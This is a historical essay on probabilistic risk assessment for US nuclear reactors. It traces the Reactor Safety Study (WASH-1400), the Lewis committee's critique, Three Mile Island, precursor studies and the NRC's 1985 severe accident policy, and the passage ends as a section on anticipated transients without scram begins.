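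In 1953, the director of statistics at General Electric's Hanford works, where reactors made plutonium for weapons, suggested treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes. Analysts would estimate the probability of each link and then combine the probabilities. The company gave up trying to produce realistic figures after eight months. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) explains that the engineers could not imagine every path to failure and that their failure records did not suit the calculation. The statisticians and engineers also knew little about each other's fields. The estimates for the unpublished 1965 update of WASH-740 were no better. By Bartel's account, the AEC understood that the most optimistic ones were wrong because nobody knew how to allow for common-cause failures.

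Farmer's 1967 proposal showed how a regulator could use accident probabilities if someone could supply them. He plotted the size of an iodine-131 release against its probability and drew a line across the graph as the limit. An accident above the line was too frequent for its size, so the designer had to make it rarer or less severe. If only the average release per year mattered, an accident that released ten times as much iodine would have to be ten times rarer. Farmer believed that the public minded one large accident more than many small ones, so he bent the line to require large accidents to be rarer still. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an engineering dean in Los Angeles, proposed comparing the risks and benefits of all technologies on a common scale. He concluded that nuclear power was safer than almost any other technology.

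### Why the AEC wanted the numbers

In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked to see the 1965 update. The AEC refused but promised him a new study. It planned to spend about $200,000 and assign a few staff members, but they were busy with license applications and made no progress. In 1971 a federal court ordered the agency to consider a broader range of hazards in its environmental reviews, and the emergency cooling hearings damaged its reputation further. The AEC looked for an outsider to lead a much larger effort and chose Rasmussen.

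Its leaders hoped for a favorable answer. The general manager, R. E. Hollingsworth, thought the new report would "bury WASH-740," according to a colleague's notes. Commissioner James Ramey did not want Rasmussen to study consequences until he had produced convincing estimates of the probabilities. "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it," Ramey said. He also had the staff add a comparison of nuclear and everyday risks, which grew into the report's executive summary. He relented in May 1973, after Rasmussen offered a rough estimate of one in a million for a meltdown with serious health effects. Wellock calls this figure "more judgment than method"; Rasmussen had done little of the detailed analysis by then.

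The AEC was therefore counting on a particular result before the work was done. This is a good reason to distrust how the agency presented the study, but a weaker reason to distrust the calculations, because the team reported a much higher meltdown frequency than the commissioners had expected.

### How the calculation worked

Saul Levine of the AEC ran the project from day to day. About 60 people worked on it for three years, at a cost of around $4 million. They published a draft in August 1974 and the final report, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study*, in October 1975. Engineers usually call it WASH-1400.

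The team began by locating all the radioactive material at a plant. They concluded that a large release could happen only if the fuel in the core melted, so they looked for events that could start a meltdown. These initiating events were either loss-of-coolant accidents or transients. In a transient, something other than a leak, such as a loss of power from the grid, forces the reactor to shut down, and the plant must then remove the decay heat.

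For each initiating event, the analysts drew an event tree. The tree starts with the event and moves forward in time, splitting into a success branch and a failure branch wherever a safety system has to act. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence, and the analyst finds its frequency by multiplying the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each branch along the path. Adding up the frequencies of the paths that end in melted fuel gives the core-melt frequency.

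A fault tree supplies the probability that a system fails. It works backward from the failure to its possible causes. Bell Labs had developed fault trees in 1962 for the American ballistic missile program. They connect causes through two kinds of logical gate:

- An "or" gate means that any one of the causes is enough. A pump may fail because its motor does not start (4 times in 1,000), because a valve sticks (2 in 1,000), or because a worker left another valve closed after maintenance (4 in 1,000). For small probabilities the analyst can simply add these, which gives 10 in 1,000, or 1 in 100.
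- An "and" gate means that all the causes must occur together. If a system fails only when two independent pumps both fail, the analyst multiplies 1 in 100 by 1 in 100 and gets 1 in 10,000.

Rasmussen's team had planned to use fault trees for the whole study, but found them poorly suited to accidents in which several safety systems depend on one another. The team combined fault trees with event trees, which Wellock considers the study's main innovation. This let the analysts use past failures to estimate the probability of an accident that had never happened.

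The Reactor Safety Study took failure rates for pumps, pipes and valves partly from nuclear plants and partly from other industries. It also estimated how often operators and maintenance workers made mistakes. Many of these figures were imprecise. The team argued that errors of a factor of ten or more were often unimportant because the risks being calculated were so small. That argument is reasonable for comparing reactors with hazards thousands of times more likely, but it is a poor one for a regulator deciding whether a plant meets a numerical limit, since a tenfold error could easily change the answer.

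For each meltdown sequence, the analysts then estimated how much radioactivity would escape. This depended on how and when the containment failed, and on whether water sprays or filters had removed material from the air inside. They sorted the results into release categories, each with its own probability, and combined these with weather records from reactor sites and census figures for the surrounding population. They used a computer to calculate 140,000 combinations of release, weather and population. They also accounted for evacuation, using data from past non-nuclear emergencies.

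### A small event tree and one shared failure

*Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a simple event tree that starts with a broken pipe, then follows the reactor's shutdown, its emergency pumps and the removal of heat afterward. A smaller version with invented numbers can show how the arithmetic works and where it can go wrong.

Suppose a plant has a small leak once in 100 reactor-years and always shuts down successfully. It must then inject emergency water and, later, carry the heat away. Each task has two pumps, either of which is enough, and each pump fails once in 100 demands. If all the failures are independent, each task fails once in 10,000 demands.

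In a million reactor-years there are 10,000 leaks. Injection fails after one of them. It works after the other 9,999, but heat removal fails after about one of those. Either failure melts the core, so there are about two meltdowns in a million reactor-years, or one every 500,000.

Now suppose all four pumps draw electricity from one switchboard, which fails once in 1,000 demands. In 10,000 leaks, it would fail about ten times, stopping all four pumps each time.

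| Cause of the meltdown | Melts per million reactor-years, pumps independent | Melts per million reactor-years, shared switchboard |
|---|---|---|
| Both injection pumps fail separately | 1 | 1 |
| Both heat-removal pumps fail separately | 1 | 1 |
| The switchboard fails | left out | 10 |
| **Total** | **2** | **12** |

The total is now six times as high, about one meltdown in 83,000 reactor-years, although none of the pumps has become less reliable. The best remedy is now a second, separate switchboard, which would reduce the risk far more than extra pumps would. Adding a third pump for each task would lower the risk only from 12 in a million to about 10 in a million. An analyst who overlooked the switchboard would calculate a hundredfold reduction from the same pumps, from 2 in a million to 2 in 100 million.

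A plant has thousands of components, so the analysts could not examine every possible connection among them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission acknowledged in the report that common-cause failure was the most uncertain part of the work. The team believed they had ruled out most of the connections as unimportant and studied the rest in enough detail. They also noted that their calculations closely matched the available records of whole-system failures.

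### One meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years

Rasmussen's team analyzed two plants in detail, the largest pressurized-water reactor and the largest boiling-water reactor then about to start operation. Surry 1 in Virginia, the pressurized-water reactor, keeps its cooling water under enough pressure to prevent boiling and uses it to heat a second circuit that makes the steam. Peach Bottom 2 in Pennsylvania, the boiling-water reactor, makes steam in the reactor vessel itself. The team then extended its results to the 100 reactors it expected to be running by about 1980.

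The Reactor Safety Study put the frequency of a core melt at about one in 20,000 reactor-years, compared with one in 17,000 in the draft. The uncertainty was a factor of five either way, giving a range from one in 4,000 to one in 100,000. At the central estimate, 100 reactors would have one chance in 200 of a meltdown each year, or about one in seven over 30 years. The estimate was about 50 times higher than many experts had assumed, since they had thought the figure was closer to one in a million per reactor-year.

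The expected consequences were much milder than WASH-740 had led people to believe. The most likely result of a meltdown was less than one death and less than $1 million of damage outside the plant. The team expected the molten core to burn through the containment floor eventually, but by then much of the radioactive material would have settled inside the building, and the soil would trap most of the rest. The containment could also burst early, with far worse results, but the team judged this less likely. In the worst case they calculated, which had a probability of about one in a billion per reactor-year, 3,300 people would die soon after the accident and property damage would reach $14 billion.

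The ranking of causes surprised people more than either figure. Regulators had spent the previous decade focused on the complete rupture of the largest pipe, but small leaks, transients and human error contributed more to the risk. A small leak can be harder to handle than a large one. When a large pipe breaks, the pressure in the reactor drops quickly, and powerful low-pressure pumps can flood the core. After a small break the pressure stays high, so the plant has to use high-pressure pumps that deliver less water, and more depends on the operators.

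The team also identified a loss of all electric power as an important danger. At the pressurized-water plant, the largest single contributor the team found was a problem with check valves, which are meant to let water flow only one way. By 1978, the problem had been addressed at the reactors that had it. Levine soon compared the results with existing regulations and found some too strict and others inadequate.

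### The comparison with meteors

Few policymakers or members of the public read beyond the executive summary, which contained the comparisons Ramey had wanted. According to the summary, the chance that an accident at any of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people was one in a million per year, about the same as the chance of a meteor striking an American population center. Fires, air crashes and other non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than reactor accidents to kill large numbers of people. An individual's annual chance of dying was one in 4,000 from motor vehicles and one in five billion from a reactor accident.

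These comparisons placed figures from long historical records, such as those for air crashes, beside figures from a new and largely untested calculation. The team also counted only deaths soon after an accident. In a note below the text, they explained that they had done this for consistency, since they had no matching data on delayed deaths from other hazards. The choice favored reactors, because radiation can cause cancer decades later, while air crashes mostly kill at once.

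Other figures in the summary show how much this mattered. For an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year, the team predicted about 170 cancer deaths a year, most of them over a few decades, which comes to about 5,000 deaths in 30 years. With 100 reactors, the annual chance of such an accident is one in 10,000, a hundred times the chance in the meteor comparison. The broader claim holds up better, because one in 10,000 is still much lower than the summary's figures for a hurricane (one in 25 per year) or an earthquake (one in 50) that kills 1,000 people.

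Rasmussen's team declined to say whether the risk was acceptable because they thought a broader part of society should decide. But when the NRC released the report on October 30, 1975, it called it a "soundly based and impressive work" and announced that the risk from nuclear plants was very low compared with other natural and man-made risks.

### The critics and the Lewis committee

Some of the AEC's own experts had never accepted such claims. In May 1975 Hanauer, by then at the NRC, wrote in a memo that "probabilistic numbers 'prove' nothing". Critics outside the agency pointed out that NASA, which had adopted fault trees in the 1960s, was backing away from them because the results were too uncertain. The government nonetheless used the study as proof that reactors were safe. *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977), an independent evaluation by the Union of Concerned Scientists, challenged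 this position. The group also objected to the study's treatment of quality assurance, the checks meant to catch faulty equipment and construction. A failure rate measured on sound pumps will be too low for pumps with a hidden manufacturing defect.

Representative Morris Udall complained that the NRC had made the study seem more certain and complete than it was. He asked for an independent group to write a new summary. In July 1977, the NRC instead appointed seven experts to review the whole study, led by Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The group included past critics and past defenders of the study.

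After a year of hearings and study, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues concluded in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978) that they could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain that the uncertainty was larger than the factor of five Rasmussen's team had claimed. Lewis repeated this on television in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* and added that he thought Rasmussen agreed.

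One problem was that no analyst can list every possible accident sequence. An analyst can at most show that the missing ones probably add little to the total, and the committee was not convinced that Rasmussen's team had shown this for fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error, which it had treated as minor contributors. Event trees are also best suited to systems that either work or fail, but a valve may leak and a fire may be small or large. Rasmussen's team had left out sabotage because it found no convincing way to estimate its probability.

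Robert Budnitz, a member of the committee who later directed research at the NRC, judged the study more favorably in 2015. He thought it had missed no important accident sequences and that its frequencies were "more or less right." He could draw on decades of research that nobody had in 1978. The study had considered only plants running at full power.

The committee was harshest about statistics, and especially about a shortcut for common-cause failures called the square-root bounding model. The analysts calculated a low and a high estimate for the probability of a failure, multiplied them, and took the square root:

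P = √(P_low × P_high)

The analysts used the square-root formula, for example, to estimate the chance that three neighboring control rods in a boiling-water reactor would all fail to insert. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. For the low estimate, they assumed that the rods fail independently, so all three would fail once in a trillion attempts. For the high estimate, they assumed that in 1 percent of the cases in which one rod failed, all three did, so all three would fail once in a million attempts. The formula combined the two estimates into one in a billion.

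Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind." The low estimate assumed that the connection the analysts were trying to measure did not exist, yet it lowered the answer by a factor of a thousand. An ordinary average of the same two estimates gives roughly one in a million. The effect on the overall result was smaller than this suggests. The NRC's staff later estimated the chance that the whole shutdown system would not work, using a real failure that a test had revealed at a German reactor. Their figure was four to five times as high as the one from Rasmussen's team.

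Other faults biased the estimates in different directions. The analysts sometimes derived a whole range of failure rates from a few data points. They applied results from two plants to 98 others without adding any uncertainty for the differences, although many reactors lacked a pump control that lowered one kind of meltdown risk at Peach Bottom by a factor of ten. But they also tended to overstate the risk by giving operators little credit for improvising, as the staff at Browns Ferry had done during the 1975 fire. They "smoothed" their release categories by adding a tenth of the probability of each neighboring category, which the committee called "plain wrong" even though it raised the estimated risk.

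Reactors had not operated long enough to confirm Rasmussen's estimate. By 1978 the largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a meltdown, which showed only that meltdowns were probably rarer than one in 100 reactor-years. His estimate was 200 times lower. One committee member, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever justify high confidence in a figure so far below what experience could confirm.

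The committee also found the report "inscrutable." Reviewers could hardly follow a calculation from beginning to end, and the report ignored or evaded some valid criticisms of the draft. The committee found that the executive summary described the report poorly and did not make the uncertainties or the full consequences of an accident clear enough.

### Ranking weaknesses and estimating the total

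Despite all this, Lewis and colleagues thought the method was sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. They called the study a substantial advance and the most complete picture of reactor accident probabilities then available. They complained that the agency had failed to act on the study's most useful result, which was that transients, small leaks and human error were important contributors to the risk. Neither the research program nor the regulatory staff had given these enough priority.

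This praise is consistent with the criticism because the committee was judging two different uses of PRA. One is to rank a plant's weaknesses so that engineers know what to fix first. The other is to add up all the sequences to calculate how often the plant will melt down, which requires far better data. In the small event tree above, if the true failure rates of every pump and the switchboard are twice the analyst's estimates, the total rises from 12 meltdowns in a million reactor-years to 28, but the switchboard is still by far the largest contributor. Errors that affect all the components in a similar way change the total much more than the ranking.

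If the analyst leaves out the switchboard, the ranking is also wrong, and the plant's owner spends money on pumps. A PRA can reliably compare only the sequences it includes, so the committee's doubts about fires and earthquakes applied to both uses.

Analysts have continued to disagree about the absolute level of risk. Lochbaum, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, compared NRC and industry estimates for ten of the most serious events at American plants between 1969 and 1979. On average, the industry's risk figure was about 12 percent of the NRC's. For ten serious safety violations after 2000, it was about 13 percent, although both sides by then had better models and much more data. These comparisons probably overstate the usual gap, because Lochbaum chose events that the NRC had rated as severe, which favors cases where its estimate was unusually high. Even so, specialists studying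 the same equipment often reached very different totals.

### The statement of January 1979

The NRC accepted the committee's findings on January 18, 1979. In a statement sent to Congress, it withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate. It also said that it no longer considered the study's estimate of the overall risk of a reactor accident reliable.

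The commissioners still supported wider use of PRA in regulation, and their instructions to the staff followed the committee's distinction closely. The staff could use PRA to compare accident sequences or alternative designs, as long as they took the committee's criticisms into account. They could not use the study's probabilities as the main basis for any regulatory decision, or compare nuclear risk with other risks without stating how wide the uncertainty was. Anyone who received the study from then on would also get the Lewis report. The staff had to check how far earlier licensing decisions had relied on the study's figures and, by the end of June, write detailed procedures for using PRA.

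Newspapers concentrated on the withdrawal, and *The New York Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Agency Revokes Support for Safety Study". Many people inside the agency seem to have taken the statement as a warning. Tom Murley recalled that it "had a chilling effect on the staff", according to *The Reactor Safety Study*, the NRC's short history of the episode. Murley had helped Rasmussen start the project and later directed the NRC's reactor regulation office. Levine, by then head of research, still wanted to fill the gaps that the committee had found, including the treatment of fires, earthquakes and human error. Most of that work began only after March 28, when a small leak and a series of operator errors led to the accident at Three Mile Island.

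## Three Mile Island: the first severe accident and the rules that followed, 1979 to 1988

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, a pressurized-water reactor near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, was running at 97 percent power when its feedwater pumps stopped at 4:00 a.m. on March 28, 1979. Two weeks later President Jimmy Carter appointed the twelve-member President's Commission on the Accident at TMI, led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate. The commission reconstructed the first hours almost minute by minute. Its account can be compared with what the plant's designers and Rasmussen's team had foreseen.

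### From a stopped pump to a melted core

Feedwater takes heat from the reactor's cooling water by boiling in the steam generators. When the feedwater stopped flowing, the reactor's water heated up and expanded, and a relief valve opened on top of the pressurizer, the tank that controls the pressure in the cooling circuit. Eight seconds after the feedwater pumps stopped, the control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. Designers expected disturbances like this during a plant's life and had planned for them, and Rasmussen's team had included them among the transients it studied.

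Emergency feedwater pumps then started, but a closed valve on each of the two supply lines blocked the water. An operator saw that the pumps were running but missed the two warning lights, one of which was under a maintenance tag. The single-failure rule required designers to allow for the loss of one line, not both. Rasmussen's team had made some allowance for maintenance errors of this kind. An operator opened the valves after eight minutes. The commission concluded that the delay had confused the crew but had not significantly affected the outcome.

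The relief valve mattered far more. It should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, when the pressure had dropped, but it stuck open for two hours and 22 minutes. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve's opening mechanism no longer had power, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut. The plant was losing coolant through a small leak. Section 50.46 covered small leaks too, but regulators expected a large one to be the worst case. The President's Commission found that the NRC had paid too little attention to leaks of this size and to how likely they were. Rasmussen's team had ranked small leaks as a greater risk than large ones.

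As the pressure fell, two emergency pumps came on and delivered about 1,000 gallons a minute. The commission concluded that the accident would have been little more than a minor inconvenience if the operators had left them running. But the water level in the pressurizer was rising, and the operators took this to mean that the whole circuit had plenty of water. They had been trained not to let the pressurizer fill completely, because that would make the pressure harder to control. After about two and a half minutes they turned off one pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. Steam bubbles soon formed in the reactor and pushed more water into the pressurizer, so the level stayed high while the circuit emptied. In the first 100 minutes the circuit lost about 32,000 gallons, over a third of its capacity.

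Neither design-basis analysis nor probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) had dealt adequately with operators turning off working equipment. In a design-basis analysis, engineers allowed for one failed component but not for this kind of error. In the memo *Interim Research Information Letter 136 Accident Sequence Precursor Program*, Minogue (1983), the NRC's director of research, judged that a PRA could readily predict which safety functions would fail in such an accident. But he acknowledged that analysts were poor at modeling operators who took a harmful action, as opposed to omitting a necessary one.

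The operators missed other signs of the leak. The drain pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F. One emergency procedure gave 200°F as a sign that the valve was open, but the pipe had already been running hot for some time because of a slight leak. About 100 alarms went off within minutes, and the operator Craig Faust told the commission that he "would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel."

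The crew closed a backup valve at 6:22 a.m. but did not restore the full flow of emergency water for almost another hour. By 6:48, as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot core stood above the water. Parts of it reached 3,500 to 4,000°F or more; the limit in section 50.46 was 2,200°F. About half of the fuel melted, according to the NRC's history of its severe accident decisions. Far more of the cladding reacted with steam than the 1 percent the rule allowed, and hydrogen exploded inside the containment that afternoon.

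The containment survived, as the AEC had assumed in its 1962 siting calculation. But the operators restored cooling before the fuel could melt through the reactor vessel, so the accident did not settle the Ergen task force's question of whether the building could hold a molten core that nobody managed to cool. Pumps also moved as much as 8,000 gallons of slightly radioactive water from the containment to a neighboring building before the operators stopped them.

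### The warning from Davis-Besse

Much the same thing had happened 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, a plant near Toledo, Ohio, whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. In September 1977 the plant lost feedwater, a relief valve stuck open, and the operators cut back the emergency water because the pressurizer level was rising. They recognized the leak after about 20 minutes and closed the backup valve. The reactor had been running at only 9 percent power, so it produced little decay heat, and the core was unharmed.

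A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox realized that the crew's mistake, turning off the emergency cooling pumps, could have damaged the core if the reactor had been at full power. In February 1978 he urged the company to tell operators at its other plants when they could safely turn off the pumps. The company sent no such instructions before the accident at Three Mile Island. The NRC had also looked into the event, but it did not warn other utilities about the operators' mistake.

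### The Kemeny and Rogovin inquiries

In its October 1979 report, the Kemeny commission blamed the accident mainly on the operators' actions but traced those actions to poor training, confusing procedures and a control room that gave them misleading information. It called for continuing studies of the probability and consequences of accidents, including meltdowns, and for emergency plans based on the kinds of accident that could happen at a given plant.

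The NRC's own Special Inquiry Group, led by the attorney Mitchell Rogovin, reached many of the same conclusions in January 1980 and criticized the method of review more bluntly, writing that the "stylized design basis accident review approach" was no longer sufficient. Reviewers using it would miss many important design weaknesses. It excluded some important accidents and took far too little account of how people behave. It also left important equipment, including the relief valve that stuck open, out of the "safety-related" category, to which the NRC applied its strictest quality requirements.

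Rogovin's criticism was similar to Farmer's in 1967, but Rogovin had an accident to support it. The calculations for the largest pipe break had done little to prepare anyone for a small leak and confused operators.

### Estimating risk from near misses

A single accident was weak evidence of how often such accidents would happen. By 1978, the largest plants had run for a total of about 300 reactor-years. The chance of a meltdown in that time was about 1.5 percent at Rasmussen's central estimate and about 7 percent at the top of his range. His estimate might have been too low, or the industry might have been unlucky.

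The Lewis committee had suggested that analysts could learn more from the same operating record by studying precursors, real events that completed part of a sequence leading to core damage. The NRC commissioned such a study from Oak Ridge in June 1979. *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982) screened about 19,400 reports of events at American plants between 1969 and 1979, examined 529 in detail, and identified 169 precursors.

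For each precursor, Minarick and Kukielka estimated how likely severe core damage had been, given what had already gone wrong. If a plant had lost its feedwater, they estimated the chance that the remaining safety systems would also fail. If a safety system had been out of order without an accident, they estimated the chance that the plant would have needed it during that time. Suppose a backup cooling system is broken for a month, and the plant needs it once a year on average. If the only other means of cooling fails once in 100 attempts, the chance of core damage is 1/12 × 1/100, or one in 1,200. They classed 52 precursors as significant because the probability of severe core damage was at least about one in 1,000. About 38 percent of these involved human error.

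From these probabilities they estimated the frequency of severe core damage at 1.7 to 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years, or one accident every 220 to 590 reactor-years. For the 72 reactors operating in 1979, that would mean one every three to eight years. The rate was 34 to 90 times Rasmussen's estimate for a core melt, but the two are not strictly comparable because a core can be badly damaged without melting completely.

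Three events dominated the result, and Three Mile Island alone accounted for about half of it. The others were the Browns Ferry fire and a 1978 incident at Rancho Seco in California, where a mishap with a light bulb cut off power to many of the plant's instruments. William Cottrell, who directed the Oak Ridge center responsible for the study, asked in his preface whether anyone could say if an accident like Three Mile Island could have been expected every four years or every 100. He thought the estimate could be two or three times too low, or 10 to 100 times too high.

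The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the utilities had founded after the accident, argued in September 1982 that the estimate was 30 times too high. Its reviewers reasonably objected that Oak Ridge had used simplified diagrams that did not match the equipment at real plants, had counted some irrelevant failures and had given operators too little credit for improvising. But they also lowered the estimate in two ways that are harder to defend. They added the reactor-years from 1979 to 1982 without adding the precursors from those years, which was bound to lower the rate. They also took credit for repairs made after Three Mile Island, which makes sense for estimating future risk but does not show that the risk was lower in the 1970s.

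After the reviews, Oak Ridge lowered its range only slightly, to between 1.3 and 3.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. Minogue compared this with an average of about 0.3 per 1,000 from the PRAs then available, and considered the two consistent if the three dominant events were left out, assuming the industry had fixed their causes. Leaving them out is a large concession, because they include the only severe accident in the record. He regarded the frequency as the least reliable product of the work and the list of significant events as the most reliable, much as the Lewis committee had trusted PRA more for ranking weaknesses than for estimating total risk.

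The NRC continued the program on those terms. Its staff later concluded that the risk from precursors was falling, but that the absolute frequency remained very uncertain, partly because the data left out earthquakes, floods and high winds. By 1999 the NRC was judging its own performance partly by whether the industry had more than one significant precursor a year (NRC, 1999).

### The licensing pause and the action plan

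The NRC stopped issuing operating licenses after the accident while it worked out what to change. In June 1980 it set out requirements for new plants, taken from an action plan that the staff had compiled from the investigations. When the ACRS reviewed a draft of the plan, it complained that the plan was so comprehensive that it obscured the most important items. The commissioners approved only part of the plan for existing reactors.

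The NRC's *Policy Statement on Severe Reactor Accidents Regarding Future Designs and Existing Plants* (1985) counted 132 types of action in response to the accident, of which 39 changed equipment, 31 changed procedures and 62 called for analyses and reports. An average plant had to complete about 90 of them. Utilities improved their emergency feedwater systems, instruments and emergency centers, and by 1985 they had finished about 90 percent of the work. The commissioners had no doubt that safety had improved, but they thought it was impractical to calculate by how much.

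### Hydrogen and evacuation

Most of these changes were meant to prevent an accident or help operators control one. The hydrogen rule, 10 CFR 50.44, was the NRC's first significant action to limit the damage from a severe accident. Its requirements depended on a containment's size and design. General Electric's older Mark I and Mark II containments were small, so hydrogen could quickly reach a dangerous concentration in them. Their owners had to fill them with an inert gas to keep the hydrogen from burning. Mark III containments and those that used ice to condense steam needed igniters, which burn off hydrogen before much accumulates. Large dry containments like the one at Three Mile Island were exempt because hydrogen would be more diluted in them.

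Researchers later recognized that the igniters needed electricity and so would not work if a plant lost all its power. Hydrogen could then build up, and restoring the power might set it off. The NRC could not reach a general conclusion on whether to add backup power supplies and left each owner to consider them.

Emergency planning had received little attention before the accident. In 1975 the ACRS warned that planners lacked a good range of accident scenarios, and the following year a group of state radiation officials asked the NRC to name the worst accident they should prepare for. In December 1978 a joint task force of the NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency recommended planning for a range of accidents of different size and timing, including the severe releases described in the Reactor Safety Study, rather than for a single worst accident. It proposed planning zones of about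 10 miles for direct exposure to the radioactive cloud and 50 miles for contaminated food and water.

The NRC wrote these recommendations into its rules in 1980. It required a satisfactory emergency plan for any new operating license and gave existing plants until April 1981 to produce one. The Federal Emergency Management Agency took charge of planning outside the plants. Planners could use the Reactor Safety Study in this way without knowing the exact probability of a meltdown, as long as they had a plausible idea of how soon a release could begin and how far it could travel.

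Even these estimates were changing. In 1981 NRC researchers concluded that in most accidents the core would release iodine mainly as cesium iodide, which dissolves readily in water. In 1995 the agency published new release assumptions that could replace those of 1962.

### The rule the NRC withdrew

On October 2, 1980, the NRC announced the most far-reaching proposal, a rule it was considering on how far plants should be designed to withstand accidents beyond the design basis, including those with a damaged core. The rule could have required stronger containments or filtered vents, which release pressure from a containment while trapping much of the radioactive material. The ACRS had already asked that every plant owner study the costs and benefits of these vents. The industry set up a research program to prepare its response.

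Nearly five years later, in August 1985, the commissioners withdrew the proposal. In their policy statement they concluded that existing plants posed "no undue risk" and needed no further regulation for severe accidents unless significant new information appeared.

The commissioners had several reasons. The plants had already made the changes in the action plan. The NRC had sponsored 11 PRAs of individual plants, and the industry had sponsored many more. Analysts had found many worthwhile improvements but no need for major design changes. The weaknesses they found were often peculiar to one plant, and owners could usually fix them with a new procedure or a small modification. If the main dangers differed from plant to plant, a general rule might force every owner to pay for equipment that did little at most sites. The commissioners also wanted to make regulation more stable and predictable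 and to avoid delaying the plants under construction.

Chairman Nunzio Palladino supplied figures in a separate statement. He put the frequency of severe core damage at about one in 10,000 reactor-years. Only some damaged cores would melt on a large scale, at most about one in ten of those meltdowns would release much radioactivity, and only about one in ten large releases would cause any early death. Even if every damaged core melted, this would give

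1/10,000 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000,000 per reactor-year

for an accident with an early death. He acknowledged that the estimates were uncertain but thought it was a fallacy to demand an exact measure of the uncertainty, since precise figures would require many accidents.

### Asselstine's dissent

Commissioner James Asselstine called the policy statement "a complete failure" as a basis for rational decisions. He complained mainly that the majority had declared the risk acceptable without saying what it was or how they had dealt with the uncertainty. For a typical plant, he wrote, estimates of the core meltdown frequency ranged from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 reactor-years, and there was no proof that the middle value was correct. Allowing for uncertainty about the containment as well, he calculated that the chance of a catastrophic accident in the United States by 2000 was between 0.1 and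 20 percent. A regulator might do nothing if it accepted the lower figure but would look for ways to reduce the risk if it took the higher one seriously.

He especially doubted the containment figures. Researchers had only small-scale tests of how a molten core would behave, and he described past estimates of radioactive releases as "interpolations of extrapolations of approximations." The NRC had spent a quarter of a billion dollars in a few years trying to improve those estimates. Its staff was also just starting an analysis to help the commissioners judge how safe existing plants were, after the commissioners had already made that judgment.

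Asselstine also pointed to another serious incident at Davis-Besse, on June 9, 1985, less than two months before the commissioners issued the policy. Harold Denton, who directed reactor regulation at the NRC, wrote afterward that equipment could become less reliable than analysts routinely assumed. In an earlier letter, Denton had argued that confidence in the absence of undue risk was "no less important than the estimated level of risk itself." His argument was close to the legal standard of reasonable assurance.

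The operating record favored the majority on one point. Asselstine conceded that if meltdowns happened as often as once in 1,000 reactor-years, American plants would probably have had more close calls in their 800 reactor-years of operation. But he thought the public and Congress would not tolerate another accident like Three Mile Island, even if the containment held. He cited the Kemeny commission's view that the accident "had already gone too far to make it tolerable."

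When the majority explained why future plants should be safer, they acknowledged a similar point, that the chance of a severe accident somewhere in a large group of reactors mattered separately from the risk at each plant. The NRC expected about 120 plants to operate. At Palladino's rate of one in 10,000, the chance of severe core damage in at least one of them over 30 years would be about 30 percent. The commissioners used this argument to encourage better designs, but it applied equally to the plants they had just declared acceptable.

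The case for examining plants individually was strong, and Asselstine himself wanted a detailed search of each one. The majority's conclusion about overall safety was harder to support because they reached it before that search began. They also stated that a plant did not need the search to be adequately safe under the Atomic Energy Act. A weakness found in the search would therefore not automatically count as a failure of adequate protection, and the NRC would normally have to justify the cost of a repair under its separate test for new requirements before ordering it.

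The commissioners required applicants with new designs to meet the post-accident requirements, resolve known safety issues and complete a PRA. They also said they expected new plants to meet a higher standard of safety than existing ones, but Asselstine objected that they had not required it. The agency added the three conditions to its licensing rules in 1989, according to the NRC brochure *New Reactors*. That year, a federal appeals court ruled in *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC* that the agency could not rely on the 1985 policy to avoid considering severe accident improvements in its environmental reviews.

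### A search of each plant

The commissioners had expected to work out a method for the plant searches within two years, but the NRC did not send its request to plant owners until November 23, 1988. The agency asked each owner to carry out an individual plant examination, a systematic search for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident. It received 75 reports covering 108 reactors.

At first the NRC limited the search to accidents that began inside a plant running at full power. Owners had to consider internal flooding but could leave out fires, although the Browns Ferry fire had been one of the three events that dominated the precursor study. In June 1991 the agency asked them to examine fires, earthquakes, high winds and external floods as well.

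## Failure to shut down: setting a rule from a record of no accidents, 1969 to 1984

Oak Ridge could estimate the frequency of core damage from 169 precursors, but regulators had almost no events to study for accidents in which the reactor failed to shut down. In the loss-of-coolant accidents that the AEC planned for, the chain reaction stopped and the danger came from decay heat. In February 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the ACRS, warned that a common cause could disable the shutdown system, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*. Engineers call the rapid insertion of the control rods a scram, and named Epler's accident an anticipated transient without scram, or ATWS. It had never happened at a commercial plant, and the AEC, the NRC and the industry argued for the next 15 years about what that proved.

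### A routine disturbance at full power

The accident starts with an ordinary event, such as a turbine trip or a loss of feedwater. New plants each had about ten of these a year. Normally the control rods go in within seconds, and the standby cooling systems then only have to remove decay heat. If the rods stay out, the reactor keeps producing far more heat than those systems can remove.

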